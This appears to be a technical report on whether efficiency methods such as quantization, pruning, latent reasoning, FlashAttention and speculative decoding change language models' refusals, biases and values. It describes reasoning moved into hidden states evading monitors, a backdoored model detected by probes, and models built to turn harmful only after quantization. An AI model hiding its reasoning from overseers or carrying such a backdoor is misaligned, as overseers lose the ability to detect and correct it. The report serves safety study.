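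Changing how attention works can also reduce computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. As *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) explains, linear attention approximates these comparisons so that the computation grows only in proportion to length. The result resembles a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text. Such a summary could lose an instruction from early in a long conversation, but there seems to be no published comparison of these models' refusals or values with those of ordinary transformers.

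Context compression also reduces the computation needed to process long texts. An encoder turns a document into a shorter set of vectors, and the main model reads those instead of the full text. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that models refused less often when their input was compressed. Compression had moved the models' internal representations of harmful inputs away from the direction associated with refusal, and adding a refusal signal back to the compressed vectors restored the safer behaviour. The suggested explanation is that training rewards the encoder only for preserving meaning, not for preserving the features that trigger a refusal. If so, the model may be just as inclined to refuse harmful requests but worse at recognizing them.

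### Reasoning in hidden states

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which takes time and compute. *Latent reasoning* replaces some of this text with vectors that the model passes to itself. The immediate effect is that people can't read that part of the reasoning, so the model could become harder to supervise even if its values stay the same.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the chance to monitor written reasoning "new and fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. When reasoning moves from text into hidden states, some methods can recover part of the ability to monitor it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee on a model with a planted backdoor, in which a probe of the hidden states detected misaligned reasoning even when the answer looked fine. Attempts to translate hidden states back into text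 have only partly succeeded.

For now, models may still need to write down their reasoning on hard problems. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that current language models struggle to plan over many steps entirely in hidden states. This limit gives developers some protection, although a new training method could remove it.

Written reasoning can also affect a model's answers. Ferrara (2026) found in *QuantiBias* that letting a Qwen model reason first roughly halved how often it volunteered stereotypes, but a Gemma model showed no improvement. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that making models explain themselves before choosing an option systematically changed their position on a political questionnaire. Removing written reasoning may therefore change a model's behaviour as well as make its reasoning harder to read. It isn't known whether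 latent reasoning affects answers in the same way.

### An experiment on architecture and values

None of this research shows whether a more efficient architecture gives a language model different values. This is harder to test for architectures than for optimizers, because two architectures have different sets of weights and can't start training from the same point.

A team could extend the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, which compared billion-weight models across datasets and seeds. The team would pretrain ordinary and mixture-of-experts models on the same data, using several seeds for each, then stop them at the same loss and fine-tune them identically. If refusals differed more between architectures than between seeds of the same architecture, the architecture would be the likely cause.

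The fine-tuning should also include examples that fit two motives equally well, like the shipping game that Baines and colleagues invented. The test would then show whether one architecture learns to follow the charter more often than the other. Even if there were no difference between models with a billion weights, larger models could still differ.

### How rounding flips answers

*Quantization* stores a model's weights in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the weights have to be rounded. (Lossless compression avoids this by restoring every weight exactly.)

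Suppose a model has two weights, 0.6 and 0.4. It multiplies each by an input, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Rounding to the nearest 0.5 makes both weights 0.5.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Score before rounding | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −5) | Yes | +0.4, right | −0.5, wrong |
| (−4, 5) | Yes | −0.4, wrong | +0.5, right |
| (3, 1) | Yes | +2.2, right | +2.0, right |
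| (−1, −3) | No | −1.8, right | −2.0, right |

The model gets three of the four questions right both before and after rounding, but half of its answers have changed. *HiFA4* (2026) gives the general formula. If rounding corrects some answers and spoils others among $N$ questions, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{corrected} - \text{spoiled}}{N}$$

Both flipped answers in the example had scores close to zero. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this into a prediction. Let $m$ be the margin by which a model prefers one option to another, and suppose that rounding adds random noise with a typical size of $\sigma$. The probability of a flip is then

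$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is about 16% when the margin equals the noise, 2.3% when it is twice as large, and 0.1% when it is three times as large. In all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$.

Flips are common. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that most quantization methods kept accuracy within 1%, yet 4-bit quantization flipped 3 to 8% of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model's answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that a 27-billion-weight model changed 1.66% of its decisions in an 8-bit format and 3.20% in a 4-bit format, with no measurable change in accuracy. Running the original 16-bit weights on different software changed about 0.5% of decisions, so quantization may not have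 caused a small share of the flips.

### Bias and stated values after quantization

Flips can cancel out, leaving a model's overall tendencies unchanged. They are more likely to amount to a change in values if they mostly go in one direction.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized ten models in five ways each, to 4 or 8 bits, and tested them on 13 bias datasets. Only 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were significant after correcting for the number of tests, and these were split about equally between more bias and less. On one dataset, however, 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall score had not changed significantly.

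Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, differences that did not show up in the averages. Uncertain answers flipped far more often than confident ones, as the margin formula predicts. A model's weak tendencies are therefore more likely to change than its strong ones.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, did find a consistent direction. They asked three models 12,148 questions, such as which of two people had done something. The text never gave enough information to answer, so the right answer was always "unknown". They selected the questions on which the 16-bit model had never given the stereotyped answer in five attempts. The table shows how many of these got at least one stereotyped answer after quantization.

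| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

These figures overstate the change in bias, because questions with no stereotyped answers at the start can only get worse. Questions that had always drawn a stereotyped answer improved. The overall rate of stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5% to 24.2% as precision fell from 16 to 3 bits, while "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. At 3 bits the models had also become 10 to 83% worse on a standard measure of how well they predict text, so an ordinary quality check would probably have caught the problem.

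The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers scored answers. Hua and colleagues used some of the same questions, but their method gave the "unknown" option a probability near zero from the start, so it could hardly have detected the fall in "unknown" answers that Rath and Maliakkal observed. Hua and colleagues also didn't test any 3-bit models.

Other studies found small effects or none. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization slightly increased stereotyping and unfairness in generated text, reduced toxicity in some cases, and caused no significant change in sentiment. Ferrara compressed a 27-billion-weight Qwen model to about one bit per weight, and it still refused 98% of directly harmful requests. According to an independent judge, 24% of its answers to open-ended questions contained unprompted stereotypes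 at 4 bits and 27% at one bit. A judge from the Qwen family reported lower rates but a clearer rise, so Ferrara treats any increase as provisional.

The most direct test of stated values also found no significant overall effect from quantization. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass questionnaire to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models at three levels of quantization, with 300 variations in language, wording and format. Language, instructions and answer format did have significant effects. The questionnaire combines 62 answers into two numbers, so opposing changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

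### Refusals after quantization

The largest reported changes are in refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with at most about 7 billion weights. GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ are three popular families of quantization methods. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate for each format, in percentage points, as judged by another language model.

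| Format | Models tested | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models refused at least 10 points less often while scoring about the same or better on a measure of answer quality. Using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, didn't change which models were in this group. The study has a single author and no human judges, so the result needs replication.

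The number of bits doesn't fully explain these differences. Ferrara measured a nominally 4-bit GGUF model at 5.2 bits per weight, because the format keeps some components at higher precision. But even the 2-bit GGUF models changed much less than the worst AWQ and GPTQ ones. Another possible cause is that many quantizers select which weights to protect by running the model on sample text. If the sample contains no harmful requests, the quantizer may not protect the weights that produce refusals.

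Looking inside the model doesn't reliably reveal the damage. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that quantization mostly preserves a model's internal refusal direction, and offered this as the reason quantized models stay safer than pruned ones. The direction also barely moved in Kadadekar's experiments, with similarity above 0.97 in every case, yet some models stopped refusing most harmful requests.

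None of these studies tested whether quantization makes a model more likely to resort to blackmail or deception over a long task. But Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and others showing that an attacker can build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization. Testing the full-precision version is therefore not enough to show that the quantized one is safe.

### Pruning

*Pruning* removes weights, usually by setting the least important ones to zero. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found that pruning generally made models less trustworthy, and Llama 3.1 lost nearly 10% in robustness. Removing two weights from every group of four did more harm than removing four from every group of eight. Both remove half the weights, but the first leaves less choice about which ones to keep. Pruning without any fixed pattern did less damage but barely sped up the models.

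The effect of pruning depends on how the developer chooses which weights to remove. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) describes a method that chooses them to improve safety. After the method removed half the weights of a Llama 2 model, the model resisted 91.6% of attacks without a safety prompt, while the original model resisted 90.2% with one. The same method made a Vicuna model safer without a safety prompt but less safe with one.

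### Training in low precision

Quantizing a finished model changes it once, and the developer can compare the two versions on the same prompts. Training in low precision rounds numbers at every step, so the errors can build up. The developer also has no high-precision version to compare with unless they do a second training run. Even then, a fair comparison would need several runs at each precision, because runs can differ even at the same precision.

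There seems to be no published experiment on how low-precision training affects values, and the studies of finished models can't fill this gap. The effects of architecture and precision can also be hard to separate. *SF-Mamba* (2026) reports that a form of linear attention for images was unstable in mixed precision and needed 32-bit training, so a developer who adopted it might have to change architecture and precision at once.

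Quantization can also affect training through the reward model used in reinforcement learning. In *The Vulnerability Window*, rounding a 3-billion-weight reward model to 4 bits reversed 2.68% of its preferences without a significant loss of accuracy. The reversals were concentrated among answers with nearly equal scores. If a reward model scores an honest answer only slightly above a pleasing one, rounding could put the pleasing answer ahead. Random reversals might average out over many examples, but reversals that consistently favored one kind of answer would train the language model toward a different goal.

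## Which efficiency methods provably leave outputs unchanged?

Rounding a model's weights to four bits saves memory but changes some of its answers. Other methods save memory or time and provably leave a given model's outputs unchanged, though they differ in what they preserve.

| Guarantee | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise identical | Every stored digit | Lossless compression of weights |
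| Identical in exact arithmetic | The result, if computers never rounded | FlashAttention, key-value caching, splitting a model over machines |
| Identical in distribution | The probability of every output | Speculative decoding |
| Within a stated bound | Only a limit on how far probabilities can move | Speculative decoding with a relaxed acceptance rule |

The guarantees are listed from strongest to weakest. Only bitwise identity covers the rounded values a computer actually stores, because the proofs behind the other three ignore rounding.

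### Lossless compression

Developers usually store each weight of a language model in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent (the weight's rough size, as a power of two), and seven bits give the remaining digits. Most weights are similar in size, so the same few exponents appear repeatedly. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that the eight exponent bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information, and that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur.

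Huffman coding saves space by giving common values shorter codes. Suppose four exponents make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the weights. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 then take 1.75 bits on average instead of 2. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can recover the original sequence exactly. A BF16 weight has one sign bit, seven bits for the digits and eight for the exponent. Shortening the exponent to an average of 2.6 bits reduces the weight from 16 bits to about 10.6. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) applies the same idea to 8-bit weights, which have four exponent bits.

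Lossless compression can slow a model down. According to *ZipServ* (2026), developers rarely use it while a model is running, because traditional decompression methods are a poor match for GPUs. *Huff-LLM* (2025) mentions an earlier scheme that made BF16 models 33% smaller but also 33% slower. Simpler codes suit GPUs better. *ZipCCL* (2026), for example, compresses the numbers that machines send one another during training. It gives each of the seven most common exponents a 3-bit code and uses the eighth code to mark any other exponent, which it stores in full elsewhere. This cuts most numbers from 16 bits to 11.

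A developer can fully verify lossless compression by decompressing the weights and comparing every bit with the original. The model's outputs will also match bit for bit if the software then does the same calculations in the same order.

### Exact attention in blocks

In an attention layer, a model gives each earlier token a score and takes a weighted average of those tokens' *values*, which here are vectors of numbers. A token with score $s_i$ gets the weight $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Standard software writes the whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

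*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by processing the tokens in blocks that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. Working in blocks is hard because every weight depends on the sum over all the scores, including those in later blocks. To avoid numbers too big to store, software also subtracts the largest score from all the others before taking exponentials, and that score may be in a later block.

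The solution is to keep running totals and rescale them. For each block, the GPU computes the largest score $m$, the sum $\ell = \sum_i e^{s_i - m}$, and the weighted sum of values $o = \sum_i e^{s_i - m} v_i$. It combines two blocks by taking $m = \max(m_1, m_2)$ and

$$\ell = e^{m_1 - m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2 - m}\,\ell_2, \qquad o = e^{m_1 - m}\,o_1 + e^{m_2 - m}\,o_2$$

The output is $o / \ell$. Both totals contain the same factor $e^{-m}$, so it cancels, whatever $m$ happens to be.

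For example, three tokens with scores of 0, ln 2 and ln 4 have weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. If their values are the single numbers 7, 14 and 21, the output is 1 + 4 + 12 = 17. Now suppose the first two tokens are in one block and the third is in another.

| | $m$ | $\ell$ | $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | ln 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 3.5 + 14 = 17.5 |
| First block, rescaled by 1/2 | ln 4 | 0.75 | 8.75 |
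| Second block | ln 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Both blocks | ln 4 | 1.75 | 29.75 |

The output is 29.75 / 1.75 = 17, as before.

The running maximum comes from *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018). Dao's team proved that their full algorithm returns exactly the same result as standard attention. On a version of GPT-2, the algorithm cut the data moving to and from main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the GPU did slightly more arithmetic. The proof doesn't cover the team's faster version, which skips some blocks and is therefore only approximate.

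GPUs round their results, and FlashAttention changes where the rounding happens because it computes attention in blocks. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) measured about ten times as much numerical deviation with FlashAttention as with ordinary attention in a single BF16 forward pass. It also estimated that FlashAttention's effect on a model's weights during training was two to five times smaller than that of training in low precision.

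FlashAttention is proven to give the same output as standard attention, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can make training fail. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) investigated GPT-2 models that trained normally with FlashAttention in BF16 for several thousand steps before their loss suddenly exploded. Part of the cause was that the rounding errors were biased in one direction instead of cancelling out. Switching to standard attention or to 32-bit numbers kept training stable.

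### Caching, recomputation and splitting

Key-value caching also gives identical results in exact arithmetic. For every token, an attention layer computes a key, which it uses for scoring, and a value, which goes into the average. In most language models, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so adding a token to the end of a text doesn't change the earlier keys and values. The software can store them instead of recomputing them for each new token. Some developers shrink the cache by making several parts of the attention layer share keys and values, but this changes the calculation, so the results are no longer guaranteed to be identical.

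Recomputation saves memory by doing extra computation. To calculate gradients, training software needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. The software can instead discard many of them and compute them again when it needs them. Repeating the same operations on the same inputs gives the same numbers, and they match bit for bit if the software adds in a fixed order and reuses any random choices it made the first time.

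Large models don't fit on one GPU, so developers split the calculations across many. Suppose a layer computes 2 × 3 + 4 × 5. One GPU can compute 2 × 3 = 6 and another 4 × 5 = 20, and they then exchange and add the results to get 26. The split would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but in practice it changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

### Speculative decoding

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. Each run spends most of its time moving the weights out of memory, so checking several tokens at once takes hardly any longer than producing one. Speculative decoding therefore has a small *draft model* guess the next few tokens and the large model check them together. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language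 Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed the method independently.

Let $p(x)$ be the large model's probability for the next token $x$, and $q(x)$ the draft model's. Each round has five steps:

1. The draft model writes $K$ tokens, one after another.
2. The large model runs once and computes its own probabilities for each of these positions and the one after.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
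4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft and draws a replacement token from $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. If it accepts every token, it draws one more from the large model's probabilities.

A round therefore produces at least one token and at most $K + 1$.

The surprising part is that the small model writes most of the text, yet the text has exactly the probabilities that the large model would have given it. To prove this, consider the two ways that a particular token $x$ can appear at some position. The draft model may propose $x$ and the software accept it, which has the probability

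$$q(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \min(p(x), q(x))$$

Alternatively, the software may reject the draft and draw $x$ as the replacement. Let $\beta = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$ be the total probability of acceptance, so that a rejection has probability $1 - \beta$. Since $\max(0, p(x) - q(x)) = p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$, these amounts add up to $1 - \beta$ over all tokens, and scaling them means dividing by $1 - \beta$. The second route therefore has the probability

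$$(1 - \beta)\,\frac{p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))}{1 - \beta} = p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$$

The probabilities of the two routes add up to $p(x)$. The same argument holds at every position, given the text before it, so the probability of a whole answer is also unchanged.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with $p = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $q = (0.4, 0.6)$. The draft model proposes the first token too rarely, so the software always accepts it, giving an accepted first token a probability of 0.4. The draft model proposes the second token twice as often as it should, so the software accepts it half the time, giving an accepted second token a probability of 0.3. The software rejects the proposal with the remaining probability of 0.3. The positive part of $p - q$ is $(0.3, 0)$, so the replacement is always the first token. This raises the first token's total probability to $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$, and the output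 distribution matches $p$.

The proof holds for any draft model. If the draft model tended to comply with harmful requests that the large model refuses, the software would reject more of the draft model's tokens and run more slowly, but the probability of a refusal would stay the same. Leviathan's team used a simple table of which token tends to follow which as the draft model, and still made translation 1.25 times faster.

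Better draft models save more time. If the software accepts each token with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per round is

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{K+1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and five drafted tokens, the large model produces an average of about 3.7 tokens per pass. This takes about 1.6 times as much arithmetic, because the large model also processes tokens that the software then discards. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of 2.3 to 3.4 times on an 11-billion-weight translation and summarization model, using their smallest draft model. Chen, Borgeaud and their team made Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, about 1.9 to 2.5 times faster.

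Chinchilla solved 45.1% of the problems in a coding benchmark with ordinary decoding and 47.0% with speculative decoding. The difference is about three problems in 164, which could easily be chance. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding "within hardware numerics". They didn't expect individual answers to match, even when the model always chose its most likely token, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the text may then differ.

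### When developers relax the acceptance rule

Leviathan's team also described a faster version with a weaker guarantee. The software multiplies $q(x)$ by a number $l$ between 0 and 1 before comparing it with $p(x)$, so it accepts more drafted tokens. No token's probability can then exceed $p(x)/l$. They estimated that reducing $l$ from 1 to 0.1 would raise the translation model's speed-up from 2.5 to 5 times.

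With $l = 0.5$, the software in the two-token example accepts the second token with probability $\min(1, 0.3 / (0.5 \times 0.6)) = 1$. It never rejects a token, so the output follows the draft model's probabilities of (0.4, 0.6) instead of (0.7, 0.3). If the first token began a refusal and the second began a harmful answer, the harmful answer would become twice as likely, which the bound allows. The per-token limits multiply over a sequence, so a particular ten-token answer could become up to 1,024 times as likely. The bound sets no lower limit, so an answer that used to be common could become rare.

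Other methods called "speculative decoding" lack this bound. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a tolerance to the acceptance test and increases it when the large model is uncertain. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the same example, the software would accept the second token 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the replacement rule stayed the same, the output distribution would be (0.64, 0.36). A developer who reads that a company uses speculative decoding therefore needs to know which acceptance rule it uses.

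### Checking that the code matches the mathematics

A proof about an algorithm doesn't show that a particular program implements it. This is a serious problem for training on many machines. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 bugs in how three training frameworks split up models. Ordinary tests often miss such bugs because splitting a calculation also changes the rounding, so a small error can look like rounding noise.

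TrainVerify is a system that proves training has been split correctly across machines, without running the training. It takes two descriptions of a training step, one for a single imaginary machine and one for the real cluster, and replaces all the numbers with symbols. It then uses Z3, a program that searches for values that would make a statement false and can prove that none exist. If the two descriptions can give different results, TrainVerify produces an example.

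Doing this directly for billions of weights would be impossible, so TrainVerify divides the model into stages and checks each one separately. It also shrinks the matrices. This works because matrix multiplication repeats the same calculation for every cell, and the team proved that a result for the small matrices also holds for the full-size ones. Checking a plan to train the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs took eight hours on one machine. Checking a plan for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, took nine.

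The team then recreated 14 real bugs, and TrainVerify caught all of them. It also found new errors in nnScaler, the framework it was built on. In one, the software split a text between machines but didn't split the word positions to match, so each machine treated its piece as the start of the text.

TrainVerify treats numbers as exact, so it can't detect rounding problems. It also assumes that the low-level GPU programs and the communication software work correctly. When developers deliberately use an approximation, they can have TrainVerify check the exact version instead, but the proof then covers a calculation that the machines don't perform.

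Other systems compare programs by rewriting them with algebraic rules. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) extends equivalence checking to versions of the same model written for different frameworks, and notes that comparing test runs gives only empirical evidence.

Test runs can still reveal errors that a symbolic proof doesn't cover. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before a long run. Where rounding shouldn't matter, the system requires an exact match. For example, it trains a model for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave every weight unchanged, and compares the exported weights with the originals bit by bit.

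Where rounding does matter, Plumbline compares gradients $g$ with those from a separate, trusted implementation, $g_{\text{ref}}$:

$$s = \frac{\|g - g_{\text{ref}}\|}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

It first measures how large $s$ gets from rounding and repeated runs alone, then reports a failure if the new value is more than four times this noise level. In the runs the team examined, software with no known defect stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, while steps that failed because of a known defect reached at least 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, and a defect with a smaller effect could pass.

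### Implementation failures

Amazon's team checked five recent open models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued without an error message and the loss still fell.

One of them broke the guarantee for splitting a model. While training DeepSeek-V4-Flash on groups of eight GPUs, the software added up some gradients across the GPUs and then added up the results again. In the earlier example, the two machines would both get the correct answer, 26, and then add their answers to get 52. Here, the affected weights received eight times the correct gradient.

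Another problem occurred when loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Converting the weights to another format should preserve them, but the software swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of the 32 experts. The matrices were square, so checks of their dimensions missed the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training.

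Stopping and resuming a run should also change nothing. But when a GLM-5.3-Flash run resumed from a saved copy, the optimizer's step count was lost. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Separately, the software left the end-of-reply token out of the same model's loss, so training didn't teach the model when to stop.

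Wen and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these errors affected a model's values. But each one made the software train a model differently from how its developers intended, and at least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that appeared to train normally.

### Why these proofs are attractive as certificates

A test of values has to begin by deciding what to measure. An output-preserving proof avoids this, because whatever the model valued before, it still values. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of giving the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $\pi'$ the probabilities after the change. If

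$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

then every measurement based on the model's responses has the same expected result. This includes its stance on immigration and its rate of blackmail in a long task, where each action is also a response to what came before. It also includes tests that nobody has invented yet, and prompts so rare that no test would contain them. Nobody has to understand what happens inside the model.

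These proofs can also take little compute. TrainVerify's longest check took nine hours on one machine, whereas comparing the values of models from two pipelines could take hundreds of training runs.

Rounding is the main gap in a proof based on exact arithmetic. Even running the same weights on different software can change a few of a model's decisions. These changes are probably harmless in most cases, but the proof would need to come with a separate estimate of how common they are.

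A certificate also has to specify which model the outputs match. For example, developers can combine speculative decoding with quantization. If they quantize the large model first, the text will follow the quantized model's probabilities, including any drop in refusals that quantization caused. And if the original model sometimes lies, a method that provably preserves its outputs will also preserve how often it lies.

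Most of these proofs apply to models that have finished training. TrainVerify's proof covers training itself, but only a single step in exact arithmetic, while a full run has many steps that all involve rounding.

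## Does an output-preserving guarantee carry over to training?

A proof that two models give the same outputs applies only to the models as they are now. Training changes a model through its gradients, which depend on both its outputs and how it computes them. Two models that give the same output for every input can therefore train on the same data and give different outputs afterward.

### The same function can learn differently

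A model with one weight, $w = 0.01$, computes $y = wx$. A second model computes $y = uvx$, where $u$ and $v$ are both 0.1. The two models give the same output for every $x$.

Let $g$ be the rate at which the loss rises as the number multiplying $x$ rises. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by $-\eta g$. In the second model, the gradient is $gv$ for $u$ and $gu$ for $v$, so the product changes by

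$$\Delta(uv) \approx u\,\Delta v + v\,\Delta u = -\eta g\,(u^2 + v^2) = -0.02\,\eta g$$

The second model learns fifty times more slowly than the first at the start, but speeds up as $u$ and $v$ grow. If the right multiplier is 1 and the loss is the squared error, the second model takes about 3.4 times as long as the first to reach a multiplier of 0.5.

A difference in speed can change which solution training reaches, as well as how long training takes. Suppose a model computes $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ from two cues, and both cues equal the correct answer in every training example. If both weights start at 0.01, gradient descent ends with each at 0.5. If the second weight is instead stored as a product $uv$, with $u = v = 0.1$ at the start, training ends with about 0.94 on the first cue and 0.06 on the second. Both models fit the data perfectly, but when the cues conflict, with $x = (1, -1)$,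 the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs about +0.87. Testing the two starting models' outputs could not have revealed this difference, because those outputs were identical.

Adam would reduce the difference in speed but not remove it. Sign descent, the idealized version of Adam, moves $u$ and $v$ by $\eta$ each, so the product initially moves five times more slowly than $w$ instead of fifty times.

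This matters for methods that enlarge a network partway through development. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, introduced "function-preserving transformations", which turn a trained network into a wider or deeper one so that developers don't have to train the larger network from scratch. *Knowledge Transfer based Evolutionary Deep Neural Network for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2021), which applies the method, writes the condition as

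$$\mathcal{F}_1(x; \Omega) = \mathcal{F}_2(x; \Omega') \quad \text{for every } x$$

where $\Omega$ and $\Omega'$ are the weights before and after. The condition applies to outputs at the moment of the switch and leaves the gradients free.

One way to widen a network is to copy a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. The output stays the same, but each outgoing weight still receives the full gradient, so the sum of each copied pair changes twice as fast. The weights leading into each copy receive half the gradient they did before. The copies also receive identical gradients, so the extra unit adds nothing until some randomness separates them.

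Deepening a network can change learning less. Adding a layer that returns its input unchanged turns $y = wx$ into $y = 1 \cdot wx$. With $w = 0.01$, the initial speed of learning changes only from 1 to 1.0001. Function-preserving growth can therefore alter learning a great deal or hardly at all, and the equation above holds in both cases.

A guarantee about training has to cover the update, which means that the new program must produce the same next weights when given the same weights, data and optimizer state. FlashAttention, recomputation and splitting a model over machines all do this in exact arithmetic. If every step gives the same result, so does the whole run. In practice, computers round numbers, so the resulting weights can differ.

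### How far a rounding error spreads

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) shows how much the order of addition can matter with 4-bit numbers. In the paper's example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2.

Errors are much smaller in larger formats, but training can amplify them greatly. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run, they changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both finished at about 90%.

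They then trained 100 models that differed only in one such bit. On average, two of these models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. When the researchers varied the starting weights, the data order and everything else, the figure was 10.7%. In a small language model, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. Changing one bit didn't alter any test predictions in linear models, but the effect appeared in models with just one hidden layer.

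The sensitivity also lasted. The models varied almost as much when Summers and Dinneen trained them identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before introducing randomness. This fits poorly with the brief chaotic phase that Kwok and colleagues described, though the two studies may have measured different things. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but Chang and colleagues saw something similar in a billion-weight model. Repeated training runs from the same seed produced models that refused noticeably different requests.

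### Rounding as a fresh random seed

A faster program that rounds differently will therefore usually produce a different model from the same seed, so the change isn't strictly neutral. It may still be loosely neutral if the different rounding acts like a new random seed, changing which model a particular run produces but not how often each kind of model appears. In that case, if 5 in 100 runs used to produce a model that hides its mistakes, 5 in 100 still would. Since the original seed was arbitrary, switching would leave the developer no worse off.

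Summers and Dinneen's results only partly support this. Their one-bit changes made models vary about as much as new seeds did, but two groups of models can vary equally and still differ on average. A better test divides the usual difference between a model from the old program and one from the new program by the usual difference between two models from the old program. If the change in rounding acts only like a new seed, the ratio should be about 1.

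The argument fails when the rounding error is biased. Suppose each of 10,000 steps adds an error of size $e$. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about $100e$. If they all point the same way, the total is $10{,}000e$, and every run shifts in that direction.

Biased errors in real software have made GPT-2's loss explode during training with FlashAttention. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* traces these errors to tied attention scores. Subtracting the largest score from every score gives each top-scoring token a weight of exactly 1. When several tokens tied for the top and the numbers being averaged were mostly negative, the sums tended to round downwards. For example, one sum of about −4.704 was stored as −4.719. The resulting gradient errors pointed in a similar direction across tokens and training steps, so they accumulated.

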